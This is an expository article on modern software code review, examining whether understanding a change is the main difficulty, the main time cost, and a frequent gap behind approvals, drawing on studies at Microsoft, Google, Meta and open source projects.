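# Understanding as the main bottleneck in software code review

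## How code review works today and what an approval means

In code review, someone reads code that another person wrote, usually before it enters the version the whole team shares. Companies and open source projects use it to catch defects and make sure more than one person knows each part of a system. In a published account of its practice, Google says it requires review for almost every change, however small.

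Reviewers often say that understanding the code is the hardest part of review, and some approve code they only partly understand. This matters beyond ordinary software teams because people now also approve the work of coding agents, which are AI systems that plan, write, run and submit code over many steps with limited human direction. An agent may also present a plan, a written description of the steps it would take, and wait for a person's approval before acting.

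Most code review today is what researchers call modern code review. It is informal, runs through a software tool, and is usually asynchronous, so the author and reviewer don't have to work at the same time.

### From submission to merge

Suppose a developer is fixing a billing program that charges some customers twice. She edits a dozen lines in two files on her own copy of the code, then submits the edits together as one change, which the hosting service GitHub calls a pull request. She includes a description of the change. Google asks authors to summarize the change on the first line, then explain what they are changing and why, because a description such as "Bug fix" doesn't help the reviewer or anyone who later searches the history. Google also asks authors to leave unrelated repairs out of a bug fix. A composite change, which mixes several unrelated purposes, is harder to test and undo.

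The review tool compares her version with the shared code and displays a diff, which shows the lines added and removed with little of the code around them. If a function in a third file depends on the old billing behaviour, the diff does not show it.

Automated checks run next. At Google they start when the author first sends the change out, and they can reject it before a reviewer gets a message. They run tests and check formatting and style, so the reviewer can focus on other questions. The reviewer then opens the diff and comments on particular lines. Some comments are only for information and don't need a response. The author edits the code, uploads a new version and replies, and this process may repeat several times. Once satisfied, the reviewer records an approval, which is formal consent to merge the change into the shared code. Developers often write it as LGTM, for "looks good to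 me".

Google requires three approvals for a change. A fellow engineer confirms that the code is correct and understandable, an owner of that part of the codebase accepts the change, and someone certified in the programming language checks that it follows the company's conventions. One person usually gives all three approvals, and an author who owns the code and is certified in the language needs only the fellow engineer's LGTM ("looks good to me"). As a result, often only one person besides the author reads a change before it enters the codebase.

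### The inspections that came before

The older procedure was much more elaborate. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes the method Fagan developed at IBM. A team of about four people carried out each inspection in five operations. The team included the designer, the programmer who wrote the code, a tester, and a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project.

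| Operation | Who | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| Overview | Whole team | Learn what the material is about (Fagan thought this unnecessary for code if the team had already inspected the design) |
| Preparation | Each member alone | Understand the design, its intent and its logic |
| Inspection meeting | Whole team | Find errors |
| Rework | Author | Fix the errors |
| Follow-up | Moderator | Confirm that the author has resolved every issue |

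In the meeting, a "reader" talked the team through the material, covering every piece of logic and every branch at least once. At a design inspection, the reader was usually the programmer who would implement the design. He paraphrased it in front of the designer, so any misunderstanding had a good chance of being noticed. The team noted errors without looking for solutions, because Fagan held that a team works best with one objective at a time. If rework touched more than five percent of the material, the team inspected all of it again.

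Fagan's planning figures for systems code were 125 lines an hour for preparation and 150 lines an hour in the meeting, with sessions of at most two hours. A full inspection took a team of four some 90 to 100 people-hours. Fagan reported that at the insurer Aetna, inspections of one 4,439-statement program caught 82 percent of all the errors found up to six months into its use. The project took 46.5 programmer-days, compared with the 62 forecast by an estimating tool. These results come from a single program, and Fagan warned that they would not represent every situation.

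Few teams kept up the full procedure, and the meeting caused much of the trouble. Bacchelli and Bird's *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* cites Lawrence Votta's finding that scheduling wasted 20 percent of the time a traditional inspection took from start to finish. A 1997 literature survey by Bruce Hungerford, described in a Communications of the ACM column, found studies in which inspection meetings slowed projects by two weeks on average. The column concluded that inspectors probably did not need to meet at all. Open source developers, who rarely met in person, were meanwhile sending their changes to mailing lists and discussing them there. Review tools later kept these discussions in one place and recorded them.

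Some evidence also suggested that the formality added little. In experiments at the telecommunications company Lucent in the 1990s, variations in the inspection procedure accounted for very little of the difference in how many defects teams found, while the reviewers' expertise accounted for much more. However, those experiments compared one kind of inspection with another, so they do not establish that a team can drop the formal procedure entirely without any loss.

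Code review no longer has a separate stage for understanding. Fagan gave preparation its own objective and its own hours, and his inspection reports recorded the time spent on it. Reviewers today have to learn what a change does and judge it in the same sitting, usually alone, and they decide privately when they have understood enough.

### Five practices on which projects converged

How similar the lighter process had become from one organisation to the next was unclear until 2013, when Rigby and Bird, in *Convergent Software Peer Review Practices*, compared it across very different settings. They examined two projects led by Google (Android and Chromium OS), three at Microsoft (Bing, Office and SQL Server) and one at the chip maker AMD. For contrast they used the Lucent inspections and earlier data on open source projects such as Apache and Linux. They found five common practices:

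1. Review follows a lightweight, flexible process. The author submits a change, developers discuss it, and one or more of them approve it, with no fixed meeting and no assigned roles of Fagan's kind.
2. Reviews happen early, quickly and often. Developers review a change before it enters the shared code, and the median review took between 14.7 hours (Bing) and 20.8 hours (Android). The median Lucent inspection had taken ten days.
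3. Changes are small. The median was 44 changed lines at AMD and on Android and 78 on Chromium OS, against 263 at Lucent.
4. Two reviewers find an optimal number of defects. The median review had two active reviewers, even at Microsoft, where authors typically invited three or four.
5. Review has turned from finding defects into solving problems as a group. AMD's tool had a field for the number of defects found, and 87 percent of reviews recorded none, although the reviewers did discuss and fix problems.

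Many organisations arrived at the same habits, which is good evidence that the habits are workable. Rigby and Bird acknowledge that it is a conjecture that they are also the most effective. None of the projects kept reliable counts of defects, so Rigby and Bird used substitutes such as the number of comments, which also include questions and remarks on style. They based the word "optimal" in the fourth practice on older inspection experiments and on the observation that extra reviewers added few comments. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) reports that Google has since settled on a median of one reviewer for its main codebase.

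Rigby and Bird's 2013 study is limited as evidence about understanding for two reasons. For Android and Chromium OS, it includes only reviews with at least one comment from a human reviewer, so it leaves out changes that reviewers approved without comment. It also estimates that review increases the number of files a developer "knows about" by 66 to 150 percent, depending on the project, but it counts a file as known if the developer has either changed or reviewed it. The estimate therefore assumes that reviewers know the code they have reviewed, and can't show whether they do.

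### What an approval may assert

On GitHub, a reviewer can comment, approve or request changes. GitHub's *Pull request reviews* defines approval as a signal that the changes are ready to merge. It does not specify what the reviewer bases that judgment on.

In the billing example, the reviewer may have traced how the double charge arose and concluded that the new lines prevent it. Official guidance generally describes this kind of approval. According to Google, an engineer who gives an LGTM vouches that the code works as described and that others can understand it. Google's guide tells reviewers to look at every line assigned to them and make sure they understand what all the code is doing. If the code is too hard to read, they should tell the author and wait for clarification. An approved change may still be imperfect, because Google's rule, quoted by Willison (2019), is that reviewers should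 generally approve a change once it definitely improves the overall health of the code.

Another reviewer may simply see no reason to object. Linux kernel developers use the tag "Acked-by" for this, as distinct from "Reviewed-by". In the Linux Kernel Mailing List's *RFC* (2007), a discussion of what reviewers should certify, one developer explained that someone who acknowledges a change "may not have read beyond the changelog", the author's summary. Ojeda's *docs*, a later patch to the kernel's instructions for contributors, likewise notes that maintainers may use the tag when they are content for a change to go in but have not reviewed it as thoroughly.

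Reviewers can also approve a change because they trust other evidence, such as passing tests or a colleague's earlier review, and this is often sensible. The kernel developer who thought little of "Acked-by" considered "Tested-by" as good as a real review, because the person giving it had at least run the code. Google's procedure allows for this kind of trust. An owner can quickly check that the first reviewer was diligent and then consider only whether the change suits that part of the codebase. This works as long as the first reviewer understood the change. If the first reviewer was relying on the owner to catch mistakes, the change can get every approval it needs even though only its author understands it.

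Review tools record some of these differences. Gerrit, an open source tool that Google engineers created, records build and test results under a separate label from reviewers' votes. Reviewers can vote +1 or +2, but according to Gerrit's documentation the two mean basically the same, except that +2 is for people with the final say over the project. The votes therefore show a reviewer's authority but not how closely they read the code. Each project can also decide what the review label means. On GitHub, the reviewer who traced the double charge and the one who glanced at the passing tests press the same button, and they leave the same record unless they add a comment.

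An approval also does not always apply to the exact code that the reviewer saw. Many Google engineers give an LGTM together with a few comments, expecting the author to make the corrections and merge without another round of review. Gerrit by default keeps a reviewer's vote when the author moves an unaltered set of edits onto a newer version of the shared code. The diff is the same, but the code around it may have changed.

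An approval without comments does not by itself show whether the reviewer understood the change. A reviewer who understood everything and found nothing wrong may have had nothing to write. Comments are also weak evidence of understanding, since anyone can suggest a better name for a variable without knowing what the program does with it. In a shallow review, the reviewer understands the change only superficially and bases the verdict on other signals, such as passing tests or trust in a colleague. Such a review may include several comments or none.

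### Three claims about understanding

Change understanding means knowing why someone made a change, what the change does, and how it affects the rest of the system. The idea that this is the main bottleneck in code review combines at least three claims, each of which can be true without the others.

One claim is that understanding is the main difficulty reviewers face. Difficulty is partly a matter of experience, so interviews and surveys of reviewers are reasonable evidence, particularly when the questions let them compare understanding with other problems, such as slow replies or disputes over design. But reviewers can report only the difficulties they noticed, so someone who misread a change without realizing it would describe the review as easy.

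A further claim is that understanding takes most of the effort. Testing it requires measuring reviewers' time, through observation or review tool logs, because people are poor judges of how they spend their time. A log can show that a file was on the screen for ten minutes, but not how much of that time went to working out what the code does and how much to checking it for faults, and in practice the two overlap. Time also doesn't always reflect difficulty. If reviewers find a change hard and give up early, understanding may be their greatest problem and still take up little of their day.

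The remaining claim, that many approvals rest on partial understanding, is the hardest to establish because an approval carries so little information. Some reviewers admit that it happens, but their admissions give little indication of how often. Researchers could get better evidence by asking reviewers, just after they approve a change, to explain its rationale or predict what the program will do in a given case, and then comparing their answers with the author's. Seeded-fault experiments, in which reviewers read code containing planted errors, test understanding less directly. The detection rate is only a rough guide to understanding, because reviewers may overlook a fault in a change they understand well, or recognise a familiar kind of fault in code they don't otherwise follow.

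## What a reviewer has to find out about a change

Understanding a change means answering several questions about it, some much harder than others. Tao, Dang and colleagues (2012), in *How Do Software Engineers Understand Code Changes?*, surveyed engineers at Microsoft to learn which ones were harder. They invited 1,279 randomly chosen people in December 2011, and 180 responded: 99 developers, 56 testers and 25 program managers, who write the specifications. The respondents had worked at Microsoft for nine years on average. About two-thirds said reviewing other people's changes was one of the situations in which they most often had to understand a change. Fewer chose fixing bugs or writing new features.

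### Fifteen questions about a change

Tao and colleagues took 15 questions from the research literature and asked respondents to rate each from 0 to 3, once for importance and once for how hard it was to answer with the tools they had. The table shows the five questions rated most important and two more that respondents found especially hard.

| Question | Average importance | Average difficulty |
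|---|---|---|
| Why did the author make this change? (rationale) | Highest of the 15 | About 1, among the lowest |
| Does it break any code elsewhere? (risk) | Above 2 | Above 2, second highest |
| Is it complete, or did the author miss a place? | Above 2 | Fourth highest |
| Is it correct? | Above 2 | No higher than 2 |
| Does it harm the design? | Above 2 | No higher than 2 |
| Do other places need a similar change? (consistency) | 1.94 | Highest of the 15 |
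| How does it alter what the program does when it runs? | No higher than 2 | Third highest |

The other eight questions concerned duplicated code, the callers of the changed code, tests, and the history of the changed lines. Respondents gave history little weight, and developers explained in interviews that they cared about the current state of the code.

The question about risk was the only one that averaged above 2 on both scales, so Tao and colleagues asked about it again in follow-up email interviews with 23 people. Fifteen fully agreed that it is important and hard to answer. Three thought the answer could be easy to find in some circumstances, and the other five gave no clear opinion. Interviewees described two main ways of checking. One is to run the tests, which helps only as far as the tests cover the change. The other is to find all the code that uses the changed part and work out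 how the change affects it, sometimes by stepping through the program with a debugger. This is especially hard when the affected code belongs to another component, because its developers may have relied on assumptions that nobody wrote down. One interviewee found none of the methods "really very satisfying", because they left too much doubt about the change.

The result for rationale surprised the researchers, since earlier studies had suggested that the reason for a change is hard to discover. In the interviews, 19 people agreed that it is easy to find, but 17 of them said this depends on an informative description, and the other two said it depends on readable code. One engineer recalled a change whose description read "refactor code". Refactoring means restructuring code without altering what it does, but this change did much more, and the engineer could not tell whether the author wanted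 faster loading, more readable code or a base for a new feature. Tao and colleagues also cite a study by Buse and Weimer of five large open source projects, in which an average of only 67 percent of changes had a message that accurately described what changed, and even an accurate message may leave out the reason.

The ratings reflect what people at one company perceived, and the survey covered understanding changes in any situation, not only in review. The researchers chose the questions, but respondents added 24 more when invited, including whether a change introduces security bugs and how it affects performance. The difficulty ratings may be more outdated than the importance ratings, because they depend on the tools of 2011.

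### Ten changed lines and thirty callers

The risk of a change is much harder to judge than its rationale. Suppose a company has a shared function that converts typed text into a date, and 30 places in the codebase call it. When the function can't convert the text, it returns an empty value, and some invoices have gone out without a due date as a result. A developer edits ten lines to make the function stop with an error instead, and she explains why in the description.

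The reviewer can learn the rationale in a minute and check in a few more that the ten lines do what the description says. To find out whether the change breaks anything, he has to know what each of the 30 callers did with the empty value, which the diff doesn't show. A sign-up form may have accepted it when customers left their date of birth blank, and those customers would now see an error. An overnight import may have skipped any record with a bad date, and would now stop at the first such record.

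If he reads 15 lines around each call, he reads 450 lines to review a ten-line diff. At the 125 lines an hour that Fagan planned for preparation, the diff would take about five minutes and the code around the calls more than three and a half hours. A reviewer looking for one specific problem can read faster, and some callers need only a glance. Others need more than 15 lines because they pass the date to other functions. If only one place called the function, he would have just 15 lines of surrounding code to read for the same diff.

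The reviewer also has to consider whether the change is complete. Callers that used to check for an empty value may now have to handle an error, and the author should have updated them at the same time. Programming tools can list the calls to a function, which helps him check for completeness and risk, but he has no such list for consistency. Someone may have copied the date function into the payroll code years ago under another name, and that copy would still return an empty value. A search for callers of the shared function won't find the copy, so the reviewer has to know or guess that it exists. This may be why the Microsoft engineers rated consistency as even harder to establish than risk.

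Review comments contain some evidence of this work outside the diff. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) examined 92,042 comments on changes that coding agents had submitted to 2,034 GitHub repositories. Of these comments, 6.5 percent named something that already existed elsewhere in the codebase, such as a function the author could have used. The odds of such a comment were about a third higher in a repository with ten times as many code files, and changes written by people showed a similar pattern. The true share is probably higher, because the automatic matching missed many references. The figure also leaves out any code that reviewers read but did not mention.

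### What tests can settle

Tests can replace part of this reading. Tests of the date function can show that it still reads valid dates and now reports an error for the unreadable text they include. Tests of the callers can show whether the callers still work, but only if they also include an unreadable date. A test that fills in the sign-up form with a valid date of birth will pass both before and after the edit, so it provides no information about the risk. If suitable tests cover 20 of the 30 callers, the reviewer has only ten left to read, or 150 lines, but he first has to find out which 20 are covered. For this reason, some of Tao and colleagues' interviewees wanted a tool that would identify the tests relevant to a change.

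Rebuilding the program also catches some mistakes. If the author had added a required input to the function, the build would fail in many programming languages at every call she forgot to update. But in many of the same languages, the build would succeed without any warning that the function now raises an error instead of returning an empty value.

A person still has to find out why the author made the change and judge whether stopping with an error is a better design than returning an empty value, because tests can't establish either. Tests of the payroll copy will keep passing, because they expect the old behaviour. When a test does fail, someone has to decide whether the new code is wrong or the test describes behaviour that the author meant to change, which requires knowing why the author made the change. Someone approving a written plan faces many of the same questions before there is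 new code to test.

### Several purposes in one change

The reviewer's job is harder still if the date fix comes with other work. A respondent to the Microsoft survey added the question of whether a change could be broken into smaller ones, and Tao and colleagues asked their interviewees about it. The interviewees described composite changes that fixed several bugs, spanned many features or touched 50 files. One said that working out which edits belong to which bug is "difficult and error-prone".

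A diff lists edits file by file, but one purpose may require edits to several files, and one file may contain edits for several purposes. The reviewer has to match each edit to a purpose before judging it, because different purposes call for different checks. A refactoring should leave the program's behaviour unchanged, whereas a bug fix should change it in one intended way. If the ten-line date edit sits among 200 lines that only rename variables, a reviewer may mistake it for more renaming and see no reason to look at the 30 callers.

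The team also has to accept or reject bundled changes as a whole. *Untangling Fine-Grained Code Changes*, a 2015 paper on separating them, points out that integrators will typically reject a bug fix along with the code formatting that came with it. Even so, Tao and colleagues' interviewees did not really object to bundling, and one said that people combine bug fixes to be more productive. They wanted a tool that would split the changes for them.

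Estimates of how often changes are composite come from limited samples. *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits* (2020) describes a study in which researchers examined 1,296 bug fixes from eight projects and judged 297 to be composite. It also cites Tao and Kim, who found that 78 of 453 changes, or about 17 percent, were composite, but cautions that this proportion may not hold beyond their sample.

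### The questions reviewers put in writing

Surveys rely on what people remember about their work. Pascarella, Spadini and colleagues (2018), in *Information Needs in Contemporary Code Review*, looked at what reviewers had actually asked. They collected 900 discussion threads that began with a reviewer's question, 300 each from the open source projects OpenStack, Android and Qt, and sorted them by hand into seven kinds:

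- Would a different solution work? (the most frequent)
- Have I understood this correctly? (second)
- Why is this change needed, or why did you do it this way? (third)
- In what context does this code run, and how does it behave there?
- Is this part necessary?
- Can someone with more expertise help?
- Should this be a separate change? (the rarest)

The most frequent kind of question asks whether a different solution would work. This is often a polite way to propose one, and authors often adopted the proposal without replying, so these questions are weak evidence that reviewers struggle to understand changes. The next two kinds of question are better evidence.

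A reviewer who finds the reason for a change in its description has no need to ask for it, so the many questions about rationale come mostly from cases where the description fell short. They are therefore consistent with the Microsoft finding that rationale is easy to learn. One interviewee told Pascarella and colleagues about descriptions that had nothing in common with the code. Risk has no category of its own among the seven. Reviewers can trace callers without asking anyone, so written questions are a poor measure of how much of that work they do.

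The setting also affects what reviewers write down. Pascarella and colleagues showed their results to three employees of a software quality company, who said they rarely wrote questions to check their understanding because they could walk over and ask the author. Likewise, the developers interviewed from the three projects considered splitting up large changes very important, but said they seldom received large ones. One explained that when 90 percent of a large change is fine, the argument over the remaining 10 percent delays the whole change.

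Asking also takes time. The median wait for a first reply was seven hours or less for every kind of question, and about 18 percent of the threads never got one. A reviewer who asks about the date function may have to put the change aside and return to it later in the day.

### When the reviewer remains confused

Ebert, Castor and colleagues (2021), in *An exploratory study on confusion in code reviews*, studied situations in which a developer is uncertain about something or cannot understand it. They analysed 54 survey responses and 307 Android review comments that expressed confusion, and identified 30 causes of confusion, 14 effects and 13 ways of coping with it.

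Missing rationale was the most common cause of confusion, with 66 of 507 mentions. Readability, performance and similar qualities of the solution came next (49 mentions), followed by unfamiliarity with the existing code (47). Ebert and colleagues later asked 62 developers how often each cause confused them. Long or complex changes ranked first, closely followed by a category that includes unclear descriptions and changes that address several issues. Missing rationale came fifth, but the differences among the top five were too small to treat as meaningful.

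About 41 percent of the respondents to the original survey said they felt confused at least half the time when reviewing changes, but only 12 percent said the same about writing their own. The sample was small and may not be representative. Emails to 4,645 Android developers brought only 17 valid responses, and the researchers found the other respondents through social media. People who often feel confused may have been more willing to answer.

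Respondents most often said that confusion led to delay (31 of 98 mentions). They also mentioned poorer reviews and extra discussion (11 each), lower confidence (10) and blind approval, or approving a change without understanding it (8). One respondent described blind approval as approving and hoping "your coworker knows what they're doing", and called it clearly the worst outcome because it lets serious bugs through. To cope with confusion, reviewers and authors most often asked for more information (36 of 116 mentions), studied the existing code (28) or talked outside the review tool (12). One respondent coped by approving blindly, choosing to "assume the best" about the change.

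Ebert and colleagues counted mentions in survey answers, not approvals, so their figures don't show how often reviewers approve changes blindly. The figures also leave out reviewers who never noticed a gap in their understanding. For example, the ten edited lines of the date function are clear, and a reviewer who reads only those lines could approve them without feeling confused.

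## Whether understanding is the main difficulty and takes most of the time

The belief that understanding is the main difficulty in code review rests largely on a 2013 study at Microsoft by Bacchelli and Bird, who concluded that understanding the code and the change is "the key aspect of code reviewing". They began without any hypothesis, including this one, and asked why people review code, what reviews produce and what makes them hard.

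### The Microsoft study of 2013

Bacchelli and Bird wrote to 100 randomly chosen people who had each approved between 50 and 250 changes in CodeFlow, Microsoft's review tool, and asked them to give half an hour's notice before their next review. Seventeen people from 16 product teams took part: nine developers, seven testers and a software architect. Each carried out a real review in front of an observer, explaining the work aloud as if to a newcomer, and then answered questions about reviewing in general. The researchers also sorted 570 review comments by topic and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers.

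Finding defects was the most common top reason for reviewing, chosen by 44 percent of both programmers and managers. Improving the code in ways that don't affect correctness, such as making it easier to read, came next, with 39 percent of programmers putting it first. The published first-place counts add up to more than 873, so some programmers apparently put several reasons first, and the percentages are more reliable as a ranking than as exact shares.

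The comments had a different balance, with 29 percent about improvements and only 14 percent, or 78 comments, about defects. Of the defect comments, 65 concerned logic errors, mostly simple ones such as an unusual case the author had overlooked, six concerned high-level problems, and five concerned security. Comments about understanding were the second most common of the nine categories. They included reviewers' questions about why an edit was made and the authors' answers.

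Bacchelli and Bird did not ask specifically about understanding, but many of the 17 people they interviewed said it was their main challenge. One senior developer said the hardest part was understanding the reason for the change, which Tao and colleagues' respondents had rated among the easier things to learn. The descriptions submitted with changes may explain the difference, since some of Bacchelli and Bird's interviewees did not find them useful.

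In the programmers' survey, 91 percent of respondents said that unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82 percent said that reviewers who know the files give different feedback, which they described as deeper and more likely to catch subtle defects. One respondent said that reviewing even a small change in unfamiliar code often means reading much more than the change itself, as with the ten-line edit to the date function. These answers are opinions, and they don't measure how much longer an unfamiliar file takes.

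### From few defect comments to poor understanding

Bacchelli and Bird hypothesized that reviewers write so much about small improvements and so little about defects mostly because they don't understand the changes well enough. They noted that people review code chiefly to find defects, but reviewers' comments seldom report any, and the defects they do report are mostly minor. Some interviewees complained about reviewers who look only for easy errors, and others admitted that they check only for obvious bugs in code outside their own area. Survey respondents rated finding defects as the purpose of review that requires the most understanding, well above improving the code.

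The hypothesis is plausible, but the share of comments about defects is poor evidence for it. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) reported a similar share at Microsoft, about 15 percent. An Entropic Thoughts blog post, *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs*, objected that such a figure does not show how many defects reviewers catch. Suppose nine of 60 review comments on a batch of changes report defects, a share of 15 percent. The reviewers caught nearly all the defects if the batch contained ten, but only a tenth of them if it contained 90. Bacchelli and Bird considered that the changes might have contained few serious defects, but they could not rule this out because they had no count of the defects in the code.

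Their sample of comments also overrepresents discussion. They drew it only from threads with at least two comments, so a defect report could not appear if the author fixed the defect without replying. A question and its answer, however, counted as two comments about understanding. Fixes without a reply seem to be common. In *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews* (2015), Bosu, Greiler and Bird found that 88 percent of single-comment threads were useful to the author, compared with 51 percent of longer threads, and suggested that authors often accept a comment just by acting on it.

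Some of the deeper criticism probably never reached the review tool. Bacchelli and Bird's interviewees talked to the code's author in person in 20 to 40 percent of cases. In a later Microsoft survey (Greiler, Bird and colleagues, 2016, *Appendix to Code Reviewing in the Trenches*), 61 percent of respondents preferred to talk face to face about an issue that might reflect badly on someone, and only 9 percent preferred the tool. A serious design flaw could easily be such an issue.

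Reviewers who are short of time or interest would also write mostly superficial comments. Several interviewees in the 2013 study said that people comment on formatting to avoid the work of a proper review. These reviewers don't understand the change either, but only because they haven't tried. Assigning them fewer reviews would probably help more than a better tool for reading code.

### Comments from reviewers who know the file

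A better test would compare reviewers who know a piece of code with reviewers who don't, and Bosu and colleagues came close to doing this. They asked seven developers to rate 145 comments they had received on their own changes. The researchers then classified another 844 comments themselves and used both sets to train a program to label comments as useful or not useful to the author of the change. The program was wrong about 17 percent of the time. It labelled about two-thirds of some 1.5 million comments from five Microsoft projects (Azure, Bing, Exchange, Office and Visual Studio) as useful.

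When people reviewed a file for the first time, 32 to 37 percent of their comments were useful, depending on the project, compared with 65 to 71 percent for people who had reviewed the file before. The share rose until about the fifth review of the same file, then levelled off at 70 to 80 percent. Having changed the file before made less difference. The largest gain was at Bing, from 60 to 71 percent, and at Exchange the figure hardly moved. On four of the five projects, the share of new employees' comments that were useful also grew during their first year.

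These results are stronger evidence that familiarity affects what reviewers write than the survey answers are, because they come from records of actual reviews. But the measure is partly circular, because it counts questions asked to understand the code as not useful. Bosu and colleagues adopted this view from the developers in the interviews, who did not consider such questions useful because they didn't improve anything. If a first-time reviewer reports two defects and asks four such questions, the reviewer scores 33 percent. An experienced reviewer who reports the same two defects and asks nothing scores 100 percent.

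The low scores of first-time reviewers are therefore good evidence that they have more to learn about the code, but weak evidence that they miss more defects. A high score doesn't show that a review was deep, since a remark about indentation counts as useful. People who review a file repeatedly may also differ from one-time reviewers in other ways, for example because code authors keep going back to colleagues who give good feedback.

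### How developers rank their problems

Greiler and colleagues asked survey respondents to compare understanding with other difficulties, which the 2013 study did not do. They interviewed 18 Microsoft developers and sat with four teams for about a week each, then surveyed 4,300 developers in March 2015 and received 911 responses. Respondents ranked the challenges they faced in code review, and the researchers scored each challenge by giving more weight to higher rankings. *Code Reviewing in the Trenches* (MacLeod, Greiler and colleagues, 2019), an article on the same research, describes which challenges affect authors and which affect reviewers. The table combines the ranking with these descriptions for the eight highest-scoring of the 13 challenges.

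| Challenge | Score | Mainly affects |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving feedback in a timely manner | 1,944 | Authors |
| Size of the review | 1,406 | Reviewers |
| Managing time constraints | 1,250 | Reviewers |
| Understanding the code's purpose | 1,243 | Reviewers |
| Understanding the motivations for the change | 962 | Reviewers |
| Obtaining insightful feedback | 917 | Authors |
| Disputes over minor issues while serious ones go unnoticed | 883 | Authors |
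| Understanding how the author implemented the change | 687 | Reviewers |

The survey divided understanding into three items, the highest of which ranked fourth. Their scores add up to 2,892, well above the score for timely feedback, but the two items about time add up to 3,194. The order therefore depends on how the items are grouped. Neither total means much, because one respondent could give points to several related items. A single item about understanding the change would probably have scored less than the three did together.

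The ranking also combines complaints from authors and reviewers. Slow feedback is a problem for authors. Among reviewers' problems, size ranks first, followed by time constraints and the code's purpose, which are almost tied. Size is partly a problem of understanding. One team lead said that a change he had just received took him at least an hour "to even look over" and that its size made it hard to see what was happening. Another developer described changes so incomprehensible that he could add nothing and could only repeat the author's explanation back.

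Understanding seems to be harder when the author is not nearby. About a tenth of respondents worked away from most of their team, and they ranked understanding the motivation for a change as their second greatest challenge, while those who sat near their colleagues ranked it seventh. The researchers watched one reviewer struggle with a change while its author was working from home. The reviewer could have looked up what the code did, but said he would have asked the author in person. Only 26 percent of respondents said they always write a detailed description before sending out a change, so reviewers often can't learn the reason for a change from its description.

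Together, the Microsoft studies support the claim that understanding is one of the main difficulties for reviewers, and perhaps the greatest. They don't show that it is clearly a greater difficulty than lack of time, and they cover only one company.

### What measurements of time can show

The claim that understanding takes most of a reviewer's time has a much weaker basis. One tester, giving his impression rather than a measurement, told Bacchelli and Bird that "understanding the code takes most of the reviewing time", and they cited this as a reason for tracing reviewers' problems with time and scheduling to understanding. They also observed that reviewers who read the description first took longer to write their first comment than those who went directly to a particular file, but they gave no durations.

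Larger studies often measure something other than reading, such as the number of review rounds. Wang, Bansal and Nagappan (2020), in *Large-Scale Intent Analysis for Identifying Large-Review-Effort Code Changes*, examined more than 100,000 changes from a Microsoft project and about 36,600 from the open source projects Qt, Android and OpenStack. They defined large review effort as more than two rounds of review. About 15 percent of the Microsoft changes met this definition, as did between 32 and 43 percent of the changes in each open source project. On Android, these changes took about ten times as long as the rest, on average. New features and refactorings were especially likely to need the extra rounds.

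This study measures effort by the number of review rounds and duration by the time from submission to resolution. Wang and colleagues explain that they used elapsed time as an estimate because review systems don't record how long people spend on each review. A change may need four rounds because two developers disagree about a design they both understand, and a confusing change may need only one because the reviewer gives up and approves it. Reviews with more rounds also tend to take longer, whatever the reason for the extra rounds, so the difference in duration is not separate evidence of difficulty.

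Other common definitions of review time also include the hours when nobody has opened the change. *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (2022) lists several. One measures the time from when the tests have passed and the author considers the change ready until reviewers reach a decision. GitHub measures the time between assigning a review and completing it. The paper also mentions a 2021 literature review in which only four of 139 studies of modern code review concerned review time.

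Meta (2022) measures the time people spend looking at a change, called Eyeball Time, separately from the time the review takes from start to finish, called Time In Review. Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023) made a similar distinction in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, which reports three randomized experiments at Meta on how to choose reviewers. A company could use logs like these to compare how long reviewers spend on familiar and unfamiliar files, and so measure the difference that 91 percent of Microsoft's programmers reported. But the logs may also count time that a reviewer spends talking to a colleague with the file open.

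Eye tracking shows more precisely where a reviewer looks. Researchers divide the screen into areas of interest, such as individual functions, and measure how long the reviewer's eyes rest on each one. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) counts a pause of more than 200 milliseconds as a fixation, a sign that the reviewer is processing the code, and treats the total length of the fixations on an area as the time spent reviewing it. If a reviewer of the date function spent two minutes on the ten edited lines and eight on the code that calls them, that would be good evidence that most of the effort went into the effects of the change rather than the edit itself.

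Eye tracking can't separate understanding from checking any better than logs can. Research on brain activity suggests that they are different kinds of work. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes an experiment that compared code review, code comprehension and the review of English prose, and found that each had a distinct pattern of brain activity. But the experiment treated comprehension and review as separate tasks, while reviewers at work do both together.

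None of these measurements shows how the time in an ordinary review is split between understanding the change and judging it. The tester may well have been right, but finding out would require a different kind of study, such as one in which researchers interrupt reviewers at random moments and ask what they are trying to do.

### Waiting for a reviewer

Another view is that the bottleneck is the wait for someone to start reading. Czerwonka and colleagues write that review is often the longest part of getting code integrated, because it requires people. One author in the Microsoft interviews described sending out a change, reminding the reviewers about a day later, and knocking on their office door half a day after that. Meta found that people were less satisfied with the process the longer the slowest quarter of their reviews took, and it made this delay its main measure of review. The company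 worried that focusing on speed alone would encourage reviewers to approve changes without reading them properly, so it tracked Eyeball Time as a safeguard.

"Bottleneck" can mean either what takes most of the reviewer's attention or what determines when a change is merged. Reviewing a change usually takes only a small part of the time its author waits. Bosu and colleagues cite a survey in which developers spent about six hours a week preparing changes for review and reviewing other people's. Rigby and Bird found that the median review at Bing took 14.7 hours from start to finish. The contrast is greater among the research software engineers surveyed in *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025). Of these, 84 percent spent at most five hours a week reviewing, yet many waited four to seven days for a first response to their own changes.

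Suppose a reviewer spends 45 minutes on a change, including 30 to understand it, and approves it two days after the author submits it. If a better description halved the time she needed to understand the change, the author would get the approval only 15 minutes sooner. The author's bottleneck is the two-day wait, even though understanding takes two-thirds of the reviewer's time on the change.

The two are connected when the reviewer has more work than she can handle. At 45 minutes per change, she can finish six or seven changes a week. If eight arrive each week, her queue grows by more than one a week, and after ten weeks about 13 changes are waiting, which is about two weeks of work. Halving the time she spends on understanding would let her finish ten changes a week, so the queue would shrink and authors would wait noticeably less. If only four changes arrived each week, the delay would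 depend mainly on how often she checked her queue, and a daily reminder would help authors more than clearer code.

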